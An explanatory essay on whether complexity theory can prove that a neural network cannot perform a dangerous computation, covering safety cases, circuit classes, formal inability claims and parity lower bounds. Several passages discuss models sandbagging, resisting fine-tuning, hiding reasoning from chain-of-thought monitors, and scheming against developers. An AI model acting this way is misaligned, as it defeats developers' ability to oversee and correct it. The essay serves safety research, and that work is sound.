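# Can we prove that a neural network is unable to perform a dangerous computation?

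## Safety cases, inability claims and networks as circuits

A company that wants to release an AI model can argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. At present, the evidence for such arguments comes mostly from tests in which people try to get the model to do something dangerous and it fails. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time or hardware a task requires, could in principle provide stronger evidence. It contains theorems proving that certain kinds of devices cannot perform certain tasks, and it can describe neural networks as devices. Asking precisely whether such a theorem could justify the safety argument for a real model requires terms from both AI safety and complexity theory.

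### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough" for a particular setting of use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Before safety cases, engineers in energy, petrochemicals and transport typically showed that a product was safe by following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. Under a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until its developer produces a convincing argument that it is safe. Civil aviation, rail, defence and healthcare now use safety cases too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its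 definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

Buhl and colleagues split a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketch what each might look like for a large language model. In their sketch, the objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The scope covers who can use the model, how they can use it, and how much better they might get at prompting it before someone has to write a new case. The evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who have tried to make the model misbehave. The arguments connect the evidence to the objective, and making that connection is most of the difficulty.

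### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the available arguments into four categories and explains them using the example of showing that a robber will not steal a diamond.

An *inability* argument would be that the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. A *control* argument would be that the robber is in jail, which for an AI system could mean being monitored or run on a sealed-off computer. A *trustworthiness* argument would be that the robber could take the diamond but is firmly committed to obeying the law. A *deference* argument would be that the manager of a hired security firm says the diamond is safe. The manager stands for another AI system whose judgement people have found reason to trust.

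Inability is the simplest of these arguments because it depends only on what the model can do. Nobody has to inspect the model's motives or the safeguards around it. But the claim has to be very broad. Clymer and colleagues want it to hold in any realistic setting, including one where the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and removed every restriction.

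They rate inability arguments as potentially strong but poor at scaling. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities already, so they expect developers to rely on inability arguments first and move to the other arguments as models improve. Those other arguments can still include inability claims, but narrower ones. A control argument, for example, requires the developer to show that the model cannot get around the controls. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a worked outline for cyber risk, similarly says that safety arguments for more capable systems will usually still rely on some claim about what the system cannot do.

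An inability claim can concern a kind of computation or a skill in the world, and the difference matters a great deal for anyone hoping to prove one. An example of the first kind is the hidden-reasoning claim, that a model cannot carry out a long step-by-step computation without writing the steps down. A developer who monitors a model by reading its written reasoning would like to know that this is true. An example of the second kind is the flaw-finding claim, that a model cannot find exploitable flaws in software, which would interest a developer worried about hacking.

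### Why a developer would want a proof

An inability claim is attractive because it requires no trust in the model's motives. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the system is safe because it could not cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". Anyone arguing that a model is trustworthy has to address the possibility that it behaves well during testing and differently afterwards, but this possibility doesn't matter if the model is unable to cause serious harm.

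In testing, one success is enough to show that a model has an ability, but repeated failures do not prove that it lacks one. The prompts may have been poor, or the model may have been sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model further on demonstrations of the task to bring out hidden abilities, but they add that researchers do not understand well when this works, and that a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training. An inability argument based on testing therefore assumes some cooperation from the model, even though it was meant to avoid that assumption. A theorem about what the network can compute would hold whatever the network's goals were, if it has any.

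Timing is another reason to want a proof about an architecture (the layout of a network, before any weights are chosen). Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI have drifted away from the practice they borrow from. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and not crashing in tests is only one part of the argument for their safety. AI developers tend to build the system and then look for problems. A proof about an architecture would be available before training started, so it would fit the older practice better than a test of the finished model does.

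None of this shows that such proofs exist for the claims developers care about. AISI expects safety cases to combine different kinds of evidence, including mathematical arguments, but says it is unclear whether formal proofs can scale to the most capable models.

### A network is a function, and nearly a circuit

Proving anything about a neural network requires an exact description of it, which we have. A network takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list. In between, it multiplies by numbers called weights, adds, and applies a few simple fixed rules, in an order that the architecture determines. Once training stops and the weights are fixed, the network is a mathematical function, with one output for each input. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, write it as f_θ, where θ stands for all the weights.

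Complexity theorists usually study a stripped-down version in which the inputs and outputs are bits, 0 or 1. Its basic component is the *threshold gate*. The gate multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a fixed threshold and 0 if it does not. Take three inputs with weights 2, 1 and −1, and a threshold of 2:

- Inputs 1, 0, 0 give a sum of 2, so the gate outputs 1.
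- Inputs 1, 0, 1 give a sum of 1, so it outputs 0.
- Inputs 1, 1, 1 give a sum of 2 again, and it outputs 1.

If the first input is 0 the sum can never exceed 1, so that input works as a veto.

The artificial neurons in real networks mostly output graded values. One common type, the ReLU, outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A pair of ReLUs can replace a threshold gate if the sum s and the threshold t are whole numbers, because ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t) equals 1 when s is at least t and 0 when it is smaller. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) uses a similar replacement to show that ReLU networks are at least as powerful as circuits of threshold gates. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, call such circuits a discrete analogue of neural networks.

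A *circuit* is a set of gates wired together without loops, so signals run one way from the inputs to the output. Its *size* is the number of gates, and its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Parity, for example, is the task of deciding whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. For three input bits, three threshold gates each read every bit with weight 1 and detect whether there are at least one, at least two or at least three 1s. A final gate with threshold 1 computes parity by reading those three results with weights 1, −1 and 1.

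| 1s in the input | At least one? | At least two? | At least three? | Sum at the final gate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Not counting the inputs, this circuit has size four and depth two. The same design for a hundred bits takes 101 gates and still has depth two.

A circuit's size measures the total amount of work, and its depth measures how much of that work has to wait for earlier results, which determines how long the computation would take with unlimited parallel hardware. Depth depends on which gates one allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only gates that take at most two numbers, so adding up n numbers requires a tree of additions about log₂ n deep. By this count, a toy network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four neurons has a depth of at most 9,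 and Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google language model, has a depth of at most 11,662. These are upper bounds because a shallower circuit might compute the same function, and finding the shallowest is probably intractable.

### Five classes of problem

Any one circuit has a fixed number of inputs. To talk about a task in general, theorists take a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and look at how size and depth grow as n grows. Growth is *polynomial* if some fixed power of n bounds it. Five classes of yes-or-no problems come up repeatedly, each containing the one before:

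- **AC0** is the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or an OR may read any number of inputs.
- **TC0** is the class that results from allowing threshold gates as well.
- **NC1** is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when each gate reads at most two inputs and the depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of n.
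- **P** is the class of problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in a polynomial number of steps.
- **NP** is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in a polynomial number of steps, whether or not it could have found one.

(Strictly, NC1 fits inside P only if a simple algorithm can write out the circuits, a condition called uniformity.)

Parity separates AC0 from TC0. The construction above puts it in TC0, and Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that it lies outside AC0. Few separations have been proved between the larger classes. Most researchers believe that NC1 is larger than TC0, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the question as a fundamental open problem. P versus NP is also open.

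In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Fortnow (2026) illustrates P versus NP with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can easily check a proposed group, which takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying all the possible ones. Proving that no efficient method exists would require, among much else, proving an inability claim about neural networks. According to Fortnow, the proof would have to rule out every choice of weights with which a network might solve Clique, the general form of the friends problem.

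Knowing that a network belongs to a small class therefore proves inability only if we can also show that the dangerous task lies outside that class. This is very hard for threshold circuits. According to Goldberg and colleagues, even for depth two, researchers are still trying to find an explicit function that they can prove needs threshold circuits of more than polynomial size.

### One forward pass at a time

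A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In one *forward pass*, the network processes all the text so far and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The program samples one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again with the same weights on the longer text, so a thousand-token answer takes a thousand forward passes.

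In a single pass, information can only move up through a fixed number of layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, point out that a longer prompt makes the corresponding circuit wider but not deeper. Given a fixed number of layers and limits on prompt length and numerical precision, they place the whole pass in TC0, where a threshold gate counts as one step however many inputs it has. With two-input gates, the depth does grow with the prompt, but very slowly. At the maximum text length Gemma 3 27B supports, only 340 of its 11,662 steps depend on the length of the text.

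To do a longer serial computation, a standard model has to write a token and read it back in. The text a model writes before answering is its *chain of thought*, and the hidden-reasoning claim depends on the idea that long computations have to pass through it. Some newer designs instead carry internal states from one pass to the next without turning them into text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) warns that such designs could greatly increase the amount of unwritten computation. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computation graphs of the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth.

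### Three kinds of evidence

An impossibility proof shows that a given architecture cannot perform the task with any setting of its weights. Bounded verification proves that one trained network meets a stated property on every input in a stated set. Elicitation is the attempt to get a model to perform as well as it can, using prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. If the model still fails, that is some evidence that it lacks the ability.

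## Stating the claim so that it can be proved

Developers usually state inability claims in ordinary language. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses the wording "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample claim that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Nobody could prove either sentence as written. "Capable" might refer to one run of the network or to what it could do after a year of retraining, and "not capable" might mean that the model always fails or only that it sometimes fails.

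### Four forms of the claim

Let N_θ(x) be the output of a network with weights θ on input x. Θ is the set of all weight settings the architecture allows, and θ₀ is the setting that training produced. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The success rate s(θ) is the chance that the network solves a task drawn at random from a stated collection.

| Form | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
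| A | No weights of this architecture compute f | ∀θ ∈ Θ ∃x: N_θ(x) ≠ f(x) |
| B | These weights give no forbidden output on any input in a set X | ∀x ∈ X: N_θ₀(x) ∉ F(x) |
| C | These weights fail under every prompt, tool and fine-tune within a budget b | ∀m with cost(m) ≤ b: s(m(θ₀)) < p |
| D | The success rate on a collection of tasks is below p | s(θ₀) < p |

In form B, F(x) is the set of outputs forbidden for input x. In form C, m is any method of getting more capability out of the model, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and m(θ₀) is the resulting system.

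Proving form A requires an exact description of the architecture and an exact definition of f, but no trained weights. Form B requires the finished weights and a rule for deciding whether any given output is forbidden. Form D requires only a collection of tasks and a way to mark the answers, because a tester can sample tasks and put a confidence bound on the rate. Form C is the hardest to establish because it covers methods that nobody has thought of. In the standard argument that Clymer and colleagues set out, a red team (people who play the attacker) looks for ways to cause harm with the model. The argument depends on the assumption that the red team is about as good at this as the model's users and the model itself.

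Unfortunately, form C is also the closest to what people mean by inability in a safety case. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes inability as failing at sets of tasks even when no human tries to prevent success, and Clymer and colleagues want the failure to persist after fine-tuning. Without a budget, a claim of this form is false of almost any model, because someone could retrain the model from scratch or give it a stronger model as a tool.

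The forms imply one another only in a few cases:

- C implies D, because using the model as it comes is one of the methods within the budget.
- B implies D if X contains every task in the collection and F(x) contains every correct solution. The success rate is then zero.
- D implies B, for the same tasks and solutions, only if p is no larger than the probability of the rarest task. With a million equally likely tasks, the success rate would have to be below one in a million.
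- A implies none of the others. B and D do not imply A, and C would do so only with a budget large enough to move the network to any weights at all.

### The two running examples

To put the hidden-reasoning claim into these forms, we need a task that seems to require many steps in a row. One candidate is following a chain of links. The prompt contains a list of links such as "A leads to F", and the model has to find the endpoint after k links from a given start. For the flaw-finding claim, the task is to read a program and produce a working exploit, which is an input that makes the program do something its owner did not intend.

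| Form | Hidden-reasoning claim | Flaw-finding claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | With any weights, the network gets at least one chain of k links wrong in a single forward pass | With any weights, the network misjudges at least one program |
| B | The trained model never gives the right endpoint immediately, for any chain in X | The trained model never outputs a working exploit for any program in X |
| C | No prompt or fine-tune within the budget raises the model's success rate without written steps to p | No prompt, tool or fine-tune within the budget raises the share of programs it can exploit to p |
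| D | Without writing anything down, the model solves less than a share p of the chains | The model exploits less than a share p of a sample of programs |

Form B doesn't suit the hidden-reasoning claim because a network can give the right answer by luck. If there are ten possible endpoints, a network that always answers "A" will be right about a tenth of the time without following any links. Form B works better for outputs that are very hard to produce by accident, like a working exploit.

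Brown-Cohen and colleagues define "without writing the steps down" mathematically. They mark certain points in the computation as interpretable, such as the tokens of the chain of thought. For each such point, they consider the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes its value from earlier interpretable points. The largest of these depths is the model's *opaque serial depth*, which for Gemma 3 27B is at most 11,662. To turn this into form A, one would have to prove that some task needs a depth greater than 11,662.

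OpenAI already uses a claim of this kind. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, it reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text, and took this to indicate that the risk of the model evading monitors "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks".

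*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a run of 37 benchmarks in which the model had to answer immediately, without written steps. The rough estimate is that Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. This form D measurement is shaky because Astra did so well on the existing benchmarks that the researchers added ten imaginary ones, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that it would score zero on them. On the short-answer benchmarks, the estimate without this assumption is 2.5 hours. Human minutes are also a poor measure of serial steps, since a network may be able to do in parallel what a person does in sequence. But Astra followed chains of up to ten links without error, so a useful version of the claim would have to be about longer chains.

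The same experiments show that we can infer little about form C from form D. Astra scored 77% on competition mathematics. Its score rose by about 12 percentage points when the researchers included the numbers from 1 to 500 with each question, although the numbers carry no information about the problem.

The flaw-finding claim is harder to defend. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Forms C and D are therefore false for the strongest models on any collection of tasks resembling that benchmark, and a developer could make the claim only about a weaker model.

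### Form A is true if every network makes one mistake

Complexity theorists usually prove form A, but it can be true of a very dangerous architecture. Suppose f is parity on 100 bits, which has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible inputs. Form A holds even if the best setting of the weights gets all but one of them right. Likewise, form A of the flaw-finding claim would hold for an architecture that could find the flaw in every program ever sold and failed only on one contrived program that nobody uses.

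Form A also allows each setting of the weights to fail on a different input, so there may be no single input on which every setting fails. Further training could correct the network's one error and introduce a harmless one on another input.

A safety case would need a limit on the success rate of every network with the architecture:

∀θ ∈ Θ: s(θ) < p

Theorists call this *average-case* hardness, while the original form A is *worst-case* hardness. The average-case version is much more useful because it implies form D for the trained weights and covers all the fine-tuning in form C, whatever the budget, since ordinary fine-tuning only moves a network from one point of Θ to another. It also covers prompts, as long as the theorem still holds when someone fixes part of the input in advance. It does not cover tools, which add computation from outside the network. For yes-or-no questions, p must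 be above one half, because some network in Θ always gives the more common answer and so is right at least half the time.

However, the average-case version depends on which tasks are in the collection. A developer could infer little about the software hospitals run from a theorem about randomly generated programs.

### Finding every flaw is impossible, and models find flaws

One inability claim that has been proved is that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program contains an exploitable flaw. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

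Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI and sketch the proof. It relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish running on a given input. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm solves it. For flaws, the argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program M and any input i.
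2. Write a new program that runs M on i in a sealed-off part of memory and, if M ever finishes, gives control of the computer to whoever is connected.
3. The new program is exploitable exactly if M finishes on i.
4. A perfect flaw-finder could therefore solve the halting problem, so there is no perfect flaw-finder.

The theorem applies to GPT-6 Astra as much as to any other program, yet Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench. Finding an exploit doesn't require a method that works on every program. An attacker needs only one flaw in one program, can give up on programs that are too hard, and can check an exploit by running it.

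Theorists have seen the same thing happen with NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Lance Fortnow recalls a cartoon from a 1979 textbook in which an employee can't solve a problem but can tell the boss that many famous computer scientists couldn't either. People used to take this as a reason to give up. Fortnow writes that good tools now often solve or approximate the instances that come up in practice. So a developer who showed that finding flaws is NP-complete, or even undecidable, would show very little about what a model will find.

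### Rice's theorem and the checking of networks

People also use Rice's theorem to argue that nobody can verify an AI system. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from the theorem that any non-trivial alignment property is undecidable for a Turing-complete AGI, meaning one that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. The result concerns behaviour over all inputs, of any length.

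Form B concerns only one network, which always finishes after a fixed number of operations, and a finite set of inputs. Melo and colleagues note that if the input has L bits, we can run the network on all 2^L inputs and check the outputs. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only a single procedure that works for every program. Melo and colleagues add that the question can become undecidable if the network runs in a loop, as in an agent that keeps acting until it outputs a stop signal. A fixed limit on the number of steps makes the question decidable again.

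A decidable question can still be infeasible to answer by checking every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. A computer that had checked 10¹⁸ prompts per second since the beginning of the universe would have checked fewer than 10³⁶. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable amount of work. If each check took only one step, that would cover all prompts of no more than five tokens.

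A proof of form B for a language model must therefore cover huge numbers of inputs at once. This too is hard in the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, but accepts that such results don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Worst-case hardness is a weak argument against trying to check a particular network, just as it is a weak argument for trusting one.

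### Harmful knowledge has almost no complexity

Some dangerous abilities consist mainly of knowing something, such as the steps for making a weapon. A circuit lower bound is useless against these, because any finite task can be solved with a lookup table. A circuit can answer a fixed question by storing the answer, without calculating anything.

The answer could take up only a small fraction of a network's weights. A billion 16-bit weights occupy 2 GB, and a 50 kB document, which is enough for quite detailed instructions, is one part in 40,000 of that.

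Networks do not use all of those bits for storage, so the real share is larger. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up biographies and found that they stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight after training on each fact 1,000 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences of tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, and found about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised their average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for a family of small transformers (the standard architecture for language models), though this was not measured at a point in training chosen for its peak storage.

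The newest of these measurements also comes to about 2 bits per weight. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, tuned the training much more thoroughly and got 2.04 to 2.19 bits for the larger collections of facts when they counted all the weights, and the figure seems to be levelling off. They also found that the width a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. That would mean far more than 2 bits per weight for large collections if we left out the table that holds a row of weights for every person, place or relation in the data. With 49,920 facts, this table makes up 99% of the network.

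| Source | Bits stored per weight | Share of a billion-weight model that 50 kB would fill |
|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Basareh and colleagues | 2.04–2.19 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Raw size of 16-bit weights | 16 | 1 in 40,000 |

The disagreement between these estimates doesn't affect the argument, and even unfavourable training conditions don't change it much. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity fell to 1 bit per weight when the model saw each fact only 100 times, and fell by a further factor of 20 when seven-eighths of the training text was junk. At that rate, the document would still take up less than 1% of the model.

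A developer also could not use the measured capacities to prove that a model lacks some piece of knowledge. Morris and colleagues stress that they measured only a lower bound, because better training might fit more into the model. The only certain upper bound is the raw size of the weights. That bound can prove that a model is unable to reproduce arbitrary data, though this is not a danger people worry about. For example, a 2 GB model cannot reproduce every possible 3 GB file from a short prompt, because there are more such files than combinations of weights and prompt. Claude Shannon used a similar count to show that most functions need enormous circuits.

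A claim that a model is too small to know a given set of facts should last, but a claim that it is too small to have a given skill may be out of date in a year. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on obscure facts that they could not work out by reasoning. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, newer models knew no more of these facts than older models of the same size. Reasoning and following instructions, by contrast, fit into fewer and fewer weights as training methods improve.

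Lookup tables are also a problem for the hidden-reasoning claim, because a big enough table can do almost any computation with very little depth. If tables were allowed, almost any computation would count as shallow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude them by requiring the circuit's size to be polynomial in the number of weights. They admit that there may be other artificial circuits they haven't thought of, and suggest that experts might have to judge which circuits are reasonable. Sheffield and colleagues instead limit the circuit to 10²⁶ gates, which is enough for a table of all five-token prompts but not all six-token prompts.

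### Harms without a formal definition

All of these forms require an exact definition of f, F(x) or success, and nobody has given one for most of the harms in safety cases.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one example, Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company wanted to show that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued that causing such harm would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness (roughly, the model's knowledge of its own circumstances), and that the model lacked at least one of them. The argument is logically valid, and a computer could check that. But "stealth" and "situational awareness" are not mathematical terms, so the company had to support its premises with the research literature, its own threat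 modelling and tests on substitute tasks.

Goemans and colleagues see this as normal. The claims at the top of a safety case tend to be vague, such as that the system gives attackers no significant help. They get more specific further down, ending with something like a score below a certain human baseline on a certain set of tasks. Only claims near the bottom can be proved. Even if someone proved that a model fails a set of flaw-finding tasks, the safety case would still need evidence that a model which fails those tasks can't help real attackers.

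The flaw-finding claim is one of the easier cases, because we can test whether an input gives an outsider control of a program by running the program. The hidden-reasoning claim looks more mathematical, but it depends on what counts as written, which is hard to define. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows how much this definition matters. DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model, so it drafts many tokens in parallel and revises them over a series of steps. The upper bound on its opaque serial depth is 23,571 if the information passed between steps counts as readable, and 608,016 if it doesn't. These are 1.1 and 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding ordinary Gemma model.

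Sheffield and colleagues try to settle such cases with rules. A point in the computation counts as readable if the model began by imitating human-understandable material there, and if developers have not since added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Developers can apply these rules before training begins, as a form A claim requires. However, the rules do not account for what ordinary later training does to the text. If reinforcement learning turns the chain of thought into gibberish, it still counts as readable, and the hidden-reasoning claim could be true of a model whose reasoning nobody can read.

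## Proving that no weights in an architecture can do a task

Researchers have proved claims of form A since the 1960s. They typically find a limit that applies to every network with a certain architecture, whatever its weights, and then show that the task exceeds it. For example, each part of the network may read too few of the inputs, or a layer may pass on too few bits.

### Parity and the perceptron

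Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave an early example in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). Their perceptron has fixed detectors that each read some of the input bits and output 0 or 1, and a single threshold gate that adds up these outputs using trained weights. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity on n bits only if at least one detector reads all n of them.

Their proof averages over reorderings of the input, but there is a shorter one:

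1. Suppose every detector misses at least one bit and the gate still computes parity. The weighted sum is then larger for any input with an odd number of 1s than for any input with an even number.
2. Add the weighted sums for all the odd inputs and subtract those for all the even ones. There are equally many of each, so the total must be positive.
3. Pick a detector and a bit it does not read. Pair each odd input with the even input that differs from it only in this bit. The detector gives the same output for both, so its contributions to the total cancel.
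4. The same happens for every detector, so the total is zero, which is a contradiction.

The argument works for any weights and any number of detectors, so no amount of training can help.

Minsky and Papert's theorem is correct, but it only covers detectors that read part of the input. A network with one hidden layer can compute parity if every gate in that layer reads every bit, as in the parity circuit described earlier. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) recounts that David Rumelhart and colleagues described this network for any n in 1986 and showed that a network starting from random weights can learn to compute parity.

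### Parity and attention

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. In each layer, *attention heads* move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a score for every token it can read, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of those tokens' vectors. A feedforward network then processes each token's vector separately. Under *hard attention*, the token with the highest score gets all the weight. Real models use *soft attention*, in which a token with score s gets a weight proportional to eˢ, so every token gets some weight.

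Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that hard-attention transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity on long inputs. He adapted a method from circuit complexity in which one fixes some of the input bits and studies what the network does with the rest:

1. Fix a small share of the bits to values that attract the highest scores from the heads in the first layer. Each head then ignores all but a few of the free bits.
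2. Each output of the first layer now depends on only a few bits, so we can drop the layer and treat its outputs as inputs to the second.
3. Repeat this for every layer. In the end, the answer depends on at most c of the free bits, and c does not grow with n.
4. If there are more than c free bits, flipping one of the others changes the parity but not the network's answer.

Hahn shows that this works even if 90% of the bits have to stay free. But c grows extremely fast with the number of layers. Removing a layer with H heads replaces c by c(2ᶜkH + 1), where k is a constant that has to be large. Even with one head per layer and k = 10, which is too small for the proof to work, c goes from 1 to 21 after one layer and to about 440 million after two. The proof therefore applies to a two-layer network only if the input is longer than that many bits.

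For soft attention, Hahn could prove only that changing one token changes the final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the length of the input. On long inputs, the network therefore can't give the correct parity a high probability, but its answer might still be correct. Chiang and Cholak found weights that give the correct answer every time. The first layer of their transformer averages all the bits, which gives k/n, where k is the number of 1s. The feedforward network compares k/n with each token's position divided by n, and marks position k. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and another to even ones, and the difference between their outputs shows whether k is odd.

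Chiang and Cholak ran this transformer on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no mistakes. They also restored the confidence of its predictions with layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector. When they tried to train transformers to compute parity, training failed. One hand-built set of weights still refutes form A, even if training would never find it.

The construction relies on a position encoding (the numbers that represent each token's position) that is unusual because it includes the token's position divided by the length of the input. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) describes two constructions from 2025 that avoid this. One doesn't work if tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, as in most language models, and the other needs hard attention. The paper's own construction has neither problem but uses four layers.

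One layer is never enough to compute parity. The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits whose flipping would change the output, averaged over all inputs. The average sensitivity of parity on n bits is n, but for any function a one-layer transformer computes, it grows little faster than √n.

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) proves that a single attention layer with k heads and no feedforward network can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1, however long its vectors and however precise its arithmetic. The proof uses the same kind of cancellation as the perceptron proof above. Each head outputs a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums of terms that depend on one bit each. Multiplying through by the k denominators, which are all positive, leaves a sum of products with k factors.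 Each product depends on at most k of the k + 1 bits, so it cancels.

| Architecture | Can any weights compute parity? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, fixed number of layers | Not on long inputs | Hahn |
| Soft attention, one layer | Not on long inputs | Kozachinskiy and colleagues |
| Soft attention, one layer, k heads, no feedforward network | Only up to k bits | Rajaraman and colleagues |
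| Soft attention, two layers, positions given as fractions of the length | Yes, at any length | Chiang and Cholak |
| Soft attention, four layers, ordinary position numbering | Yes, at any length | Kozachinskiy and colleagues |

### How many bits one layer can pass on

Communication complexity is the study of how many bits people have to exchange to solve a problem when each knows only part of the input. It doesn't help with parity, because each person can count their own 1s and send one bit for whether the count is odd. It does give a strong result for looking things up in two steps.

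Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, consider a prompt with two lists of facts. The first list contains facts like "the mother of John is Helen", and the second contains facts like "Helen is a doctor". The prompt ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. If g gives each person's mother and f gives each person's profession, the answer is f(g(x)). In the theorem, both functions have a domain of n elements and n possible values. The proof imagines three people:

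1. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier has to answer the question. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other.
2. Grace tells Xavier the value of g(x). He now needs one value of f, but Faye doesn't know which one.
3. There are nⁿ possible functions f, so Faye needs n log₂ n bits to say which one she has. If she sends fewer, two different functions will lead to the same message, and Xavier will get some question wrong.
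4. Suppose an attention layer could answer every such question. A head's output at the question's token is a fraction (F + G + X)/(F′ + G′ + X′), where F and F′ come from Faye's part of the prompt and the other terms come from Grace's and Xavier's. Faye could work out F and F′ herself and send them to Xavier.
5. If the head's output consists of d numbers, F has d numbers and F′ is a single number. With H heads and p bits per number, Faye sends H(d + 1)p bits in total.

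The layer must therefore fail on some prompts whenever H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n. Intuitively, each head must set its weight on Faye's facts before it has any information about whose profession is needed.

The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 heads per layer with 128 numbers each. At 16 bits per number, Faye would send 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits, and n log₂ n exceeds this once n reaches about 14,350. The prompt would then contain about 28,700 facts.

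Peng and colleagues also prove that if the functions are random, the layer's chance of giving a wrong answer is at least R/(3n log₂ n), where R = n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p is the number of missing bits.

| Elements n | Bits needed to describe f | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 132,877 | none |
| 14,350 | 198,156 | just above 0 |
| 20,000 | 285,754 | 10% |
| 28,700 | about 425,000 | 18% |
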